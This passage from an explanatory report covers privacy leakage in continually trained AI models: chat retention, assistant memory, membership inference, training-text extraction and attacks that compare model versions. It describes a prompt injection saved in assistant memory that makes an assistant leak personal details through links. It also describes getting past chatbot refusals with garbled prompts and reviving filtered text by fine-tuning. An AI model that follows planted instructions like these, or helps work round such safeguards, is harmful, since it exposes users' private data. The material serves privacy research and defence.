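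Companies' published retention periods for chats vary widely. Anthropic's 2025 terms extended retention to five years for users who allow training on their chats and kept the 30-day period for those who do not. OpenAI's policy is to keep chats until the user deletes them and then remove them within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. In 2025, Google's Gemini deleted activity after 18 months by default, though users could change this. It kept chats for up to 72 hours even with the activity setting off. A company that retrained weekly on stored chats could use the same chat about 260 times in five years.

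A court can override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted, and in June 2025 the settings page did not tell users that copies of those chats would be kept. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs already preserved stayed in storage, and the publishers could still ask for certain accounts to be preserved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld a separate order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

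Stored chats have also leaked through simple mistakes. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives access to other companies' models. Neither leak required an attack on a model, and users could have protected themselves only by writing less in their chats.

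### What assistants remember

AI assistants increasingly keep notes about their users, such as facts or summaries from earlier conversations. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, distinguish these notes from what a model learned in training. The application finds the relevant notes and adds them to the model's input, which changes its answers but not its weights. If a user mentions having multiple sclerosis once, the assistant may take it into account months later when the user asks about holidays, and anyone else who can use the account may learn of the illness from the answer.

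Memory resembles a conventional database more than a trained model. Loomba and Leong point out that companies usually keep the saved information in searchable storage, where the legal duties of access, correction, deletion and security apply directly. A note about Ruth is therefore much easier to erase than a trace in the weights, but also much easier for an intruder to read. Some systems find old conversations by comparing embeddings, which are features of the text, so a stolen index may be vulnerable to the same decoder attacks as latent replay.

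Notes can also be wrong. If Ruth asks about pregnancy on behalf of her sister, the assistant may record that Ruth is pregnant and use this in later answers. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so a company's duties can extend to conclusions the system drew.

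Loomba and Leong describe how a malicious instruction hidden in a document or web page could enter an assistant's memory and affect what it does later. Once saved, the instruction can return in every conversation, whereas an unsaved one stops working when the chat ends. For example, a saved instruction might tell the assistant to include personal details in the links it produces.

An assistant's saved notes are stored separately from the model's weights, but if a provider trains on a conversation in which the assistant used a note, the note's contents can enter the weights. Deleting the note afterwards would not remove them from the model.

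### Protections and what they cost

Encryption at rest keeps stored files unreadable without a key, so it protects against a stolen disk or a copied backup. It does less against an intruder who takes over a program allowed to read the data, and it would not have helped with a database that accepted queries from anyone. A replay buffer is especially hard to protect this way because training has to decrypt it repeatedly.

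Deleting stored data after a short time limits how much an intruder can find on any one day, but it conflicts with replay, which is useful because the examples are old. A compromise is to delete the raw text after a few weeks and keep a prototype or a noisy summary, provided the class is large enough to hide individual examples. Expiry also makes erasure requests simpler to handle, since old copies are already gone. Formal privacy guarantees for a released model do not cover a raw buffer stored beside it, so the buffer needs its own limits.

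Keeping the buffer on users' devices means that one break-in no longer exposes everyone's examples. But Babakniya and colleagues point out that phones have little spare memory, people who leave take their old examples with them, and new participants have no old examples. Updates computed from the stored examples can also leak them, so this approach depends on the protections for transmitted data.

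The remaining option is to keep no examples. Störk compared methods with and without stored data on image tasks, and the loss in accuracy from storing no data depended on how the tasks differed. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training. The last column shows the best result among methods that stored neither examples nor features.

| Stream of tasks | Replay | Best without stored examples |
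|---|---|---|
| Same digits, rotated differently | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Same 20 broad categories, new kinds of object | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| New classes each time (CIFAR-100) | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| New classes each time (ImageNet-R) | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| New classes each time (bird species) | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Replay did better by two to four points when the inputs changed but the labels stayed the same. A keyboard is closer to this case, since its vocabulary stays mostly the same while people's writing changes. When the stream introduced new classes, replay did no better or did worse, partly because of how the experiment trained on the stored features. The networks also started from pre-trained features that already separated the classes well, which left less forgetting to prevent.

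The gap can be much larger when the data is spread among participants. Salami and colleagues compared methods that keep no examples with a model trained on all the data at once. On CIFAR-100, their own method reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, against 92.8 for the model trained on everything. On satellite images, the figures were 88.0 and 98.4. On a set of 196 car models, the best method that keeps no examples reached only 54.4 per cent, against 85.6. Part of this gap comes from splitting the data among ten participants, so it overstates the accuracy lost by deleting examples. A group of hospitals would still face the whole loss if they chose such a method over pooling their records.

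No method that avoids storing examples is best on every dataset. In the comparison of twelve methods on medical images, a generative replay method was the most accurate on retinal scans, and a method that expands the network was the most accurate on colorectal cancer tissue. A hospital that chose generative replay for its accuracy would still need to check the generator for copies of its patients' scans.

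## What a single continually trained model reveals

A company that deletes its logs and keeps no replay buffer can still leak training data through the model it releases. An attacker who can query only the latest version can test whether a particular record was in the training data, or try to make the model reproduce training text. How well either attack works on old data depends on how much of that data the model has forgotten during later training, and continual learning methods are designed to limit forgetting.

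### Testing for one record

The simplest membership test flags any record on which the model's error is low. But some records are easy to predict, so any keyboard model has a low error on "See you tomorrow", whether or not Ruth typed it. The error on an odd sentence can stay fairly high even after the model trains on it.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, allows for how difficult each record is. The attacker collects similar data and trains many reference models, half of them on data that includes the suspect record. Suppose the record is a patient's scan. The reference models that trained without it give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 73 per cent, and those that trained with it give about 95 per cent. The attack converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), because the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.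 The two averages become 1 and 3. Assume that both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and that the released model gives the correct diagnosis 97 per cent, a score of about 3.5. The attacker compares the heights of the two curves at that score:

e^(−(3.5 − 3)²/2) / e^(−(3.5 − 1)²/2) = e^3 ≈ 20

A score of 3.5 is therefore about 20 times as likely if the scan was in the training data. For an easy scan, both groups might average 3.5, and the ratio would be close to 1. The attacker flags the scan as training data if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

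The choice of threshold matters because members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might test. If 1,000 of 100,000 people were in the training data, an attack that flags 60 per cent of members and 40 per cent of everyone else produces 600 correct flags and 39,600 false ones, so only about 1.5 per cent of the people it flags are members. An attack that flags only 10 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of everyone else produces 100 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about half the people it flags are members. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate, the share of members flagged, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members flagged.

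An attack can score higher on average measures such as the AUC and still find fewer members at a low false-positive rate. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested several attacks on CIFAR-10. A single error threshold for all records had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.56 for a less computationally demanding form of LiRA that uses only models trained without the record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, however, the single threshold found 0.1 per cent of members, which is no better than chance, while this form of LiRA found 3.3 per cent.

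### Better attacks and better-trained models

LiRA works best with about 256 reference models, which can take six days to train on a powerful graphics processor even for small images. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by training a few reference models to copy the released model's answers. At a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the attack found over nine times as many members as the previous best attack that trains its reference models in advance, with 5 per cent of the computation. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) improves LiRA by using its results to identify the records most likely to be members, then training new reference models that include them. On handwritten digits, this raised LiRA's true-positive rate more than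 fivefold at the same false-positive rate.

These multiples start from low rates, and ordinary good training practice lowers those rates further. Jebreel and Sánchez attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in three ways. The second used stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images, and the third also started from a network pre-trained on other images.

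| Training | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA test setup | 93.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| The same, from a pre-trained network | 97.0% | 0.52% | 0.065% |

The two safer models were also more accurate. The table overstates the attacker's success, because its threshold comes from the released model's scores on its own training data. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold from reference models and assumed that 1 per cent of candidates were members, about two thirds of the records flagged in the second setup were members. The result varied widely between models. At the strictest thresholds, repeated runs also flagged quite different records.

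Overfitting may be harder to avoid in continual learning, because each task can be small and a replay buffer puts the same few examples through training many times. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the attack's success closely followed the ratio of the model's test error to its training error, which was 71 in the first setup and under 2 in the others. A developer could easily compute this ratio separately for the buffer and for new data.

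Users of a continually trained product can also supply some of its training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites studies in which attackers made membership inference much more effective by inserting malicious training examples. Ruth's employer could in principle type misleading sentences about her into the product for weeks before testing the next release.

Large language models are harder to attack this way. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When a model made one pass through an amount of text suited to its size, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. More passes made the attack more accurate, and in one model the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. The largest of these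 models is far smaller than a current chatbot, so the study doesn't settle how exposed chatbots are.

### Making a model reproduce its training text

In the standard extraction test, the attacker gives a language model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50 word for word. Attackers can now recover much longer passages from commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four chatbots the opening words of a book, told them to continue it exactly, and then repeatedly asked for more. They saw only the models' text, not the probabilities the models assigned to words. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Claude and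 GPT-4.1 complied only after the team tried hundreds or thousands of garbled versions of the instruction. Most experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less.

We can't infer much about Ruth's messages from a famous novel, since the novel's text probably appears many times in the training data. But the result matters for privacy because it shows that a chatbot that normally refuses to reproduce a text may still have nearly all of it in its weights.

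An apparent extraction can also be a good guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by running the same test on comparable text that the model never trained on. The language model OLMo 2 32B correctly continued Wikipedia passages from outside its training data for ten tokens about 24 per cent as often as passages it had trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Personal details need the same check. Anyone who knows a company's address format can guess an employee's email address, so a model that produces the right address may not have memorised it.

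Comparison with unseen text can also reveal memorisation that no attacker could extract. For Llama 3.1 70B and some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage indicated memorisation, because comparable unseen text scored even lower. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that an attacker can sometimes infer that a record was in the training set even when extracting it is impractical. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one training set, 713 were, yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to extract even the most exposed of them with 90 per cent confidence. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model reveals nothing about a person's presence in the data.

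### Does later training make old data safe?

A continually trained model may forget Ruth's March messages as it trains on newer data. The standard early study, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), counts an example as forgotten if, a given number of training steps after the model last used it, an attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate, such as the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers inserted test examples into training, removed them, and repeated the attack as training continued on other data.

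After an image classifier had trained on the inserted examples ten times, the share of the attack's positive guesses that were right fell to about 65 per cent over the next ten passes through the dataset. Researchers also inserted invented secrets into a speech recogniser's training data and ranked each one against all the strings it could have been. A typical secret ranked in about the top 1 in 16,000 when insertion stopped, in the top 1 in 50 after 10,000 more steps, and in the top quarter after another 40,000, close to where it would have been without any training. A small language model lost its inserted secrets within about 10,000 steps.

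Unusual and repeated examples faded more slowly. On images, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70 per cent for examples used ten times, but was already below that level 200 steps after a single use. Ruth's forty messages about a rare subject are both repeated and unusual. The team also found that forgetting depends on what the attacker doesn't know. An attacker who knew the entire training set and its order could replay the training, and still identified members with 97 per cent accuracy long afterwards. They stress that their tests cannot prove that a model has forgotten anything.

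Hayes and colleagues (2025) also found that records from late in training were generally more exposed than earlier ones. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, found signs of the opposite. Its team planted book passages in the training data, and those introduced during the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorised than those introduced during the next 3 trillion, though the report calls this only a potential effect. Older records are therefore often less exposed, but not dependably so.

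For a product that updates frequently, the newest data is the larger concern. Jagielski and colleagues recommend training for thousands of steps after an example's last use before releasing a model. A system that releases a version every few hours may not have time for this, so each release exposes the latest users' data when it is easiest to detect.

### Bringing back forgotten details

Forgetting can also be reversible. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, fine-tuned models on a few real pairs of names and email addresses, then asked for other people's addresses. With ten examples and less than $20, they recovered nearly 70 per cent of the tested addresses from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their analysis of the smaller GPT-2 suggests that this works because most layers still represent the name–address pairs much as they did before later training.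 That training had changed the last layer, but a little fine-tuning rebuilt it.

This attack required some genuine private data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, removed that requirement. They took models that had learned email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's emails, and trained them further on Wikipedia text. The attack then worked in three steps:

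1. The model guesses addresses for a list of names.
2. The attacker keeps the 50 guesses to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the model on those guesses and asks for the target addresses.

In one GPT-2 model, the share of target addresses recovered rose from 42 to 63 per cent after fine-tuning. It still reached 57 per cent when none of the names in the fine-tuning data belonged to anyone in the original data. A matching model that had never trained on the target addresses got 13 per cent right by guessing, both before and after the same fine-tuning, so the gain came from traces of the earlier training. The attack did much worse when no pattern linked names to answers, and it gained almost nothing after a procedure designed to remove the addresses. An attacker must be able to query the model and also needs either permission to fine-tune it or a copy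 of its weights.

In a continual system, the company does the fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that has little in common with the new data. Liu and colleagues trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, using only novels by Haruki Murakami. The models then reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, including passages of over 460 words. On average, matching runs of at least five words covered 49 per cent of a test book, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4o before fine-tuning, though most of the matches were only five to nine words long. Fine-tuning on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf had about the same effect, but machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text similar to the original training data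 restores a model's access to what it had stored.

New messages typed on a keyboard closely resemble old ones, so routine updates might revive old details without an attacker. None of these three experiments tested that. If it happens, a model that passes a privacy test in April could still leak private details in June.

### When preventing forgetting preserves people

Forgetting protects people's data only because it destroys what the model learned, and continual learning aims to prevent that loss. Replay trains the model repeatedly on stored examples, and in the experiments above, repetition made examples easier to detect and slower to fade. Penalty methods and frozen parameters preserve old weights, along with any traces of people's data in them.

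The conflict is only partial, because a model can retain an ability without retaining details about the people whose data it was trained on. A keyboard needs to keep predicting "sclerosis" after "multiple", which it can learn from thousands of other people's messages, but it doesn't need the name of Ruth's clinic. Accuracy on rare cases depends most on individual records, though, so a method that preserves it may have to preserve something about particular people.

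Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, come closest to measuring this. They scored each image in CIFAR-100 by how much more probability a model gives the correct label when trained with the image than without it. They counted images with a difference above 0.25 as memorised. They then trained a classifier on ten tasks in turn and tracked its accuracy on the memorised images from earlier tasks.

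With a replay buffer of 500 images, accuracy on the memorised images dropped sharply within two further tasks. With access to all past data, it stayed high throughout. Learning without Forgetting stores no examples and trains the model to imitate its earlier answers. With this method, accuracy fell substantially but not immediately to zero, which the team interprets as a sign that some trace remains. The model forgot memorised images faster than ordinary ones.

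In a buffer of 500 images, keeping those the model learned earliest, which tend to be typical, gave a final accuracy of 25.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for random selection and 17.3 per cent for keeping those learned last. In a small buffer, typical examples are therefore better for accuracy and probably safer for people with unusual records. The accuracy advantage shrinks as the buffer grows, because hard examples become more useful. In buffers of 10,000 or 20,000 images, reserving a tenth of the space for hard examples raised accuracy by up to 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

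This study measured whether the model still labelled old images correctly, not whether an attacker could detect them. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a model can lose accuracy on old data and still carry detectable traces of individual examples. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) likewise reports that inference risk can remain high for memorised examples after accuracy on them has dropped. Kozal and colleagues also caution that their scores come from ordinary training on the full dataset and may not identify what a continually trained model has memorised.

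Some continual learning papers run membership attacks but report average scores. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) compares ways of removing a task from a model and treats an attack score of 50 per cent, equal to guessing, as robust protection. That average could hide a few people whom an attacker can identify with confidence. A direct test of the conflict would train two models on the same stream of data, one with a method to reduce forgetting and one without, and run LiRA on the oldest records at a low false-positive rate. Neither Kozal and colleagues nor Jagielski and colleagues did this, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

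### Restricting what the interface reveals

A provider can limit what queries reveal by returning only the model's chosen answer or its top few probabilities. This removes LiRA's main input, the probability of the correct answer. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025), one attack improved as the interface revealed more, from labels alone to full probabilities, although the test used models from before and after a deletion request. But weaker membership attacks work from labels alone, and Ahmed and colleagues needed only text to recover whole books. Hiding probabilities also does not help if customers have the weights. Ruth's keyboard model is on every customer's phone, where a technically skilled attacker can read every probability it computes.

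Query limits help prevent extraction of text that a model rarely produces, such as the record that would take 230,000 attempts. They do little against membership inference, which needs only a few queries per record once the attacker has the reference models.

Output filters block certain answers after the model has generated them, and refusal training teaches the model not to give them. In the book experiments, filters lowered some of Gemini's scores for Liu and colleagues, and GPT-4.1 began refusing Ahmed and colleagues' requests after the first chapter. Neither measure removes anything from the weights. Liu and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version reproduced books readily and the assistant hardly did, but fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami brought most of the text back.

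Filters are also easier to build for books than for personal details. A provider can compare an answer with a library of known books, and it can recognise the format of a phone number or an email address. But Ruth's diagnosis consists of ordinary words that the keyboard should suggest to other people. To block it only when it refers to her, the company would need a list of its users' secrets, which would also need protecting.

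## What comparing successive model versions reveals

A clinic can publish nothing but an average and still reveal what went into it, if it keeps updating the average. Suppose it publishes the mean of a blood measurement and revises it after every 100 patients. After nine batches the mean is 50.0, and after the tenth it is 50.2. Anyone who noted both figures can work out the tenth batch on its own:

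10 × 50.2 − 9 × 50.0 = 502 − 450 = 52

Suppose most patients have values near 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and an attacker wants to know whether a patient with a value of 250 was in the tenth batch. That record raises the mean of the batch's 100 patients by 2, and the standard error of that mean is 1, so the shift is 2 standard errors. The record raises the mean of all 1,000 patients by only 0.2, and the standard error of that mean is 0.32, so the shift is 0.63 standard errors. The table shows how often an attacker who accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm would detect the patient.

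| What the attacker has | Shift, in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The means before and after the batch | 2.0 | 37% |
| Only the mean after 10 batches | 0.63 | 4.5% |
| Only the mean after 100 batches | 0.2 | 1.7% |

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that for averages of normally distributed data, only the step at which a record would have entered helps an attacker tell whether it did. They call this the isolation property. Their attacker compares how likely the whole sequence of published averages would be if the record had entered in a particular batch with how likely it would be if the record had never entered. Given the average before it, each earlier or later average is equally likely in both cases, so those steps cancel out. The error rates of the best possible attack therefore depend on the size of the batch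 and how unusual the record is, not on when the record entered or how many averages were published afterwards.

Each new batch makes it harder to learn about old records from the latest average alone. The passage of time often protects old records in a single model, but it doesn't protect them from someone who kept the averages from before and after their batch was added.

The attacker needs to know which release to test. Michel and colleagues point out that a subscription date can reveal this. Otherwise, the attacker has to test every release, and each test can raise a false alarm. Over a year of weekly releases, 52 tests with a 1 per cent risk each would produce at least one false alarm 41 per cent of the time. Bringing the overall risk back to 1 per cent takes a much stricter threshold, which lowers the chance of detecting the patient from 37 to about 7 per cent. An attacker with only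 the last of the 52 averages would have a 2 per cent chance.

### From averages to trained models

In plain gradient descent, the new weights equal the old weights minus the learning rate times the average gradient of the batch. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract the new from the old and divide by the learning rate to recover that average gradient, which is much the same information that a phone sends to the server in federated learning. The attack of Michel and colleagues then checks whether the weights moved in the direction that training on the suspected record would move them.

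Two released versions are usually hundreds or thousands of steps apart, so the recovery is only approximate. The isolation property also fails if the optimiser carries over earlier gradients, or if the attacker lacks the version just before the record entered. A replay buffer complicates isolation because it brings the record back in later updates. That repetition may not do much to protect the person the record describes, since Michel and colleagues show, for averages, that when a record enters at several known steps, the evidence from those steps adds up.

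The attack is meant mainly for auditing, which measures how much a training procedure leaks in practice. The auditor, usually the model's owner, plants an unusual record in some training runs and leaves it out of others, then counts how often the attack flags each group. Suppose it flags 5 per cent of the runs with the record and 1 per cent of those without. The record made that outcome five times as likely, so ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6, ignoring δ and sampling error. A failed attack doesn't show that ε is small, because a better attack might succeed.

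Michel and colleagues trained a simple classifier of clothing images with differential privacy, released it in five versions, and ran 1,900 trials for each audit. They planted the target record in the last of the five portions of data. The table gives the lower bound on ε that each attack established.

| ε guaranteed by the theory | Comparing weights | Comparing errors on the record | LiRA on the final version |
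|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

LiRA detected no leakage at any setting, even though the final version had just been trained on the planted record. Comparing weights did better, but it demonstrated a leakage of only 0.49. The guarantee allows up to 8, so the true leakage could lie anywhere between the two. Much of the difficulty comes from the noise. In a separate test that fine-tuned a pre-trained clothing classifier without noise, comparing weights separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly (AUC about 1.0), while attacks that used only the model's errors reached about 0.65 and 0.80.

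### Text that an update gives away

An attacker can search for text that became more probable between two versions of a language model, without having a particular record in mind. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a differential score for this. For each word in a phrase, the attacker computes its probability given the preceding words under both versions and subtracts the old probability from the new one. The score is the sum of these differences.

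A relative score divides each word's change in probability by its old probability. Suppose an update raises the probability of a rare word from 0.0001 to 0.001 and that of a common word from 0.30 to 0.33. The plain difference is larger for the common word, at 0.03 against 0.0009. The relative score is 9 for the rare word and 0.1 for the common one, so it ranks the rare word higher, and that word is more likely to come from somebody's private messages.

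With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ five-word phrases, far too many to score, so the team used beam search, which builds phrases one word at a time. At each step, the search extends every candidate with every word in the vocabulary and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics added. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in those messages and never in the Reddit data. Given the prompt "Turkey", a search that compared the two versions ranked the phrase second, while the same search on the new version alone did not place it in the top 10,000.

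The search missed the phrase without a prompt, and other phrases needed longer prompts. "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurred three times, ranked 56th when the prompt contained three of its words and first only when it contained four. Common words such as "the" also make a phrase harder to find, because an update barely changes their probability, so the search drops the candidate when it reaches them.

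The comparison revealed what the new messages were about, even without a prompt. After an update with posts from an ice hockey newsgroup, the highest-scoring phrases included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff".

An attacker with the keyboard versions from before and after Ruth's messages could type "Ruth has" into both and look for words that had become more likely. Her forty sentences would probably be much harder to find than the newsgroup phrases, because they would make up a smaller share of a dataset the size of SwiftKey's than any share the team tested.

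Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried to hide private text by mixing it with public text. They planted 50 copies of an invented five-word phrase, which could have a leakage score of at most 5. When they retrained the model from scratch, the phrase scored about 3.0 whether they added no public data or as much as the original dataset held. When they instead continued training the old model on the new data, as a continual learner does, the phrase scored 3.3 with that same amount of public data mixed in. A further stage of training on other public text before release did help, lowering the score to 0.26.

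### Learning about an update from unrelated inputs

An attacker may be able to learn about private data without querying the model on it. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) ran the same 100 randomly chosen inputs through an image classifier before and after an update and recorded how its probabilities changed, which gives 1,000 numbers for a classifier with ten classes. Training on one new picture slightly changes the model's outputs for all other pictures, and the pattern of changes depends on the new picture.

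To learn to read these patterns, the attacker trains a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on similar data. The attacker then updates copies of it in 10,000 different ways and records how each one changes. The attacker uses these records to train a second network to infer the data from the changes it caused.

When the update was a single photograph from CIFAR-10, the attack identified its class 96 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. For handwritten digits, it was correct 68 per cent of the time. For New York locations described by the times of Instagram check-ins, it identified the type of place 97 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for guessing. The team also reconstructed the added images. The reconstructions were closer to the originals than random images of the same class were, though the improvement was much smaller for digits than for photographs.

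Larger updates leaked less about each example. With 100 photographs in the update, the attack identified the most common class 29 per cent of the time, about three times the rate of guessing. The team used small networks and did not test updates of more than 100 examples, so the results are weak evidence of how much a product that trains on millions of interactions in each cycle would leak. They are more relevant to a hospital that updates a small model whenever a few new patients arrive.

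### The old version as a reference

Membership inference also improves with access to two model versions. LiRA needs many reference models to estimate how hard each record is to predict. The previous version can serve this purpose because it shows the model's error on a record before training on it. Suppose the error on an odd sentence falls from 6.0 under the old version to 4.5 under the new one, while the error on "See you tomorrow" falls from 1.0 to 0.98. A simple test on the new version would wrongly pick "See you tomorrow" as the training record because its error is lower, but the larger drop for the odd sentence suggests that it was in the new training data.

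In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested two ways to combine attack scores from successive versions of a model, subtracting one score from the other and dividing one by the other. Neither was always better. In the simplest case they analysed, training on a record lowers the error on that record by a fixed ratio when the model estimates a mean, which suits division, and by a fixed amount when it estimates a median, which suits subtraction.

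On a small classifier of clothing images, access to the old version raised the attack's accuracy from 52 to 79 per cent when the update contained 10 images. With 320 images in the update, the accuracy was 70 per cent. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

A record's place in a sequence of updates can be as sensitive as its presence. Jagielski and colleagues note that in medical data, this place could reveal when a patient contracted a disease. Their attack assigns a record to the update that most reduced the model's error on it. After eight updates of 250 photographs each, the attack correctly determined whether a photograph was in the updates, and in which one, 38 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for guessing.

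Unfamiliar data leaked more, which is a problem for continual learning because its purpose is to absorb such data. In one test, a classifier of animals and vehicles was trained on cats and aeroplanes, then updated with birds and cars. As the share of new data grew, the attack's accuracy rose from 56 to 69 per cent. When a model trained on cats and cars was updated with dogs and trucks, accuracy fell from 69 to 56 per cent. The researchers suggest that a model has to change more to fit unfamiliar data, and then fits the particular examples too closely.

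The training method also affects leakage. For small updates, training on all the data so far leaked less than training on the new data alone. For larger updates, it could leak more, though the size at which this happened varied with the dataset. Replay mixes some old data with the new, so its leakage is probably somewhere between the two, but the team did not test it.

Their audit of differential privacy came much closer to the theoretical limit than the one by Michel and colleagues. When the model trained only on new data, with guarantees between 0.12 and 1.09, the guaranteed ε was 2.0 to 3.6 times the ε that the audit demonstrated. The update contained 100 images, whereas Michel and colleagues divided the whole training set among their releases. Stronger leakage from the smaller batch is consistent with the isolation property, although other differences between the experiments may also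 have contributed. When the model trained on all the data, the same attacks demonstrated no leakage.

### Changes to an existing record

An update can also alter a record that was already in the training data. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) changed one person's marital status in a US census dataset, retrained a model that predicts income, and tested whether an attacker who knew the rest of the person's record could infer the new status. For each of the five possible statuses, the attacker measured how much the model's confidence in the person's true income bracket changed between versions, then guessed the status with the largest increase.

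When marital status changed from married to divorced, the attack was right 32 per cent of the time with both model versions and 12 per cent with only the new one, compared with 20 per cent for a blind guess. When the change was from married to separated, the attack did better with only the new version, at 51 per cent against 43, but this was due to a bias in its guesses. Across all training records, the single-version attack answered "separated" or "widowed" for 77 per cent of people, when only 4 per cent had either status.

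Rare values were easier to infer here too. In a set of loan records, the attack identified a borrower's move from California to South Dakota 65 per cent of the time and a move from California to New York 6 per cent of the time. Most of the tests trained both versions from the same random starting point, and the attack succeeded less often when the team used different ones. A continually trained model starts each update from the previous version's weights, so it may offer less of this accidental protection than retraining from scratch.

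### Dating a person's data

In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) present an attack that, unlike the attacks above, tracks a record as it enters the training data, leaves it and perhaps returns. They call the task temporal membership inference and use an illness to show why it matters. A person sends an online service many health questions while ill, and the service trains on them. After recovering, the person stops asking and later requests deletion of the sensitive questions. An attacker who can tell when the model was using those questions can roughly date the illness.

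The entry date follows soon after Ruth's questions, so it does point to her illness. But Fu and colleagues count a record as a member until an update deliberately removes its influence, so the exit date would reveal when Ruth's deletion request took effect, which might be months after she recovered. If she never asked for deletion, her record would have no exit date.

The attacker is an ordinary customer who has a copy of the suspected record and can query every version. Each version returns its probability for every possible answer. The attacker does not know the model's design, its training data or its method of updating, and cannot influence the training. The attack has three stages:

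1. **Imitation:** The attacker trains a shadow model on other data and updates it many times, adding and removing records. This yields sequences of versions for which the attacker knows exactly when each record entered and left.
2. **Labelling:** For each record, the attacker lists the model's confidence in the correct answer, version by version. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order, learns to mark each version as an entry, an exit or no change. It looks at several versions on either side, not just the neighbouring pair.
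3. **Pairing:** The attacker merges repeated marks and matches each exit with the entry before it. This rules out impossible histories, such as a record leaving before it arrived.

Looking across more versions helps because adding and removing a record affect the model's confidence in it differently. After a record is added, confidence rises quickly and then stays fairly steady. After removal, it keeps fluctuating as the model trains on other data, and some of these swings are as large as those caused by real additions. In one example, a record left the training data at update 36 and returned at update 70. An attack that compared neighbouring versions placed the return at update 40, and one that tested each version separately placed it at update 46.

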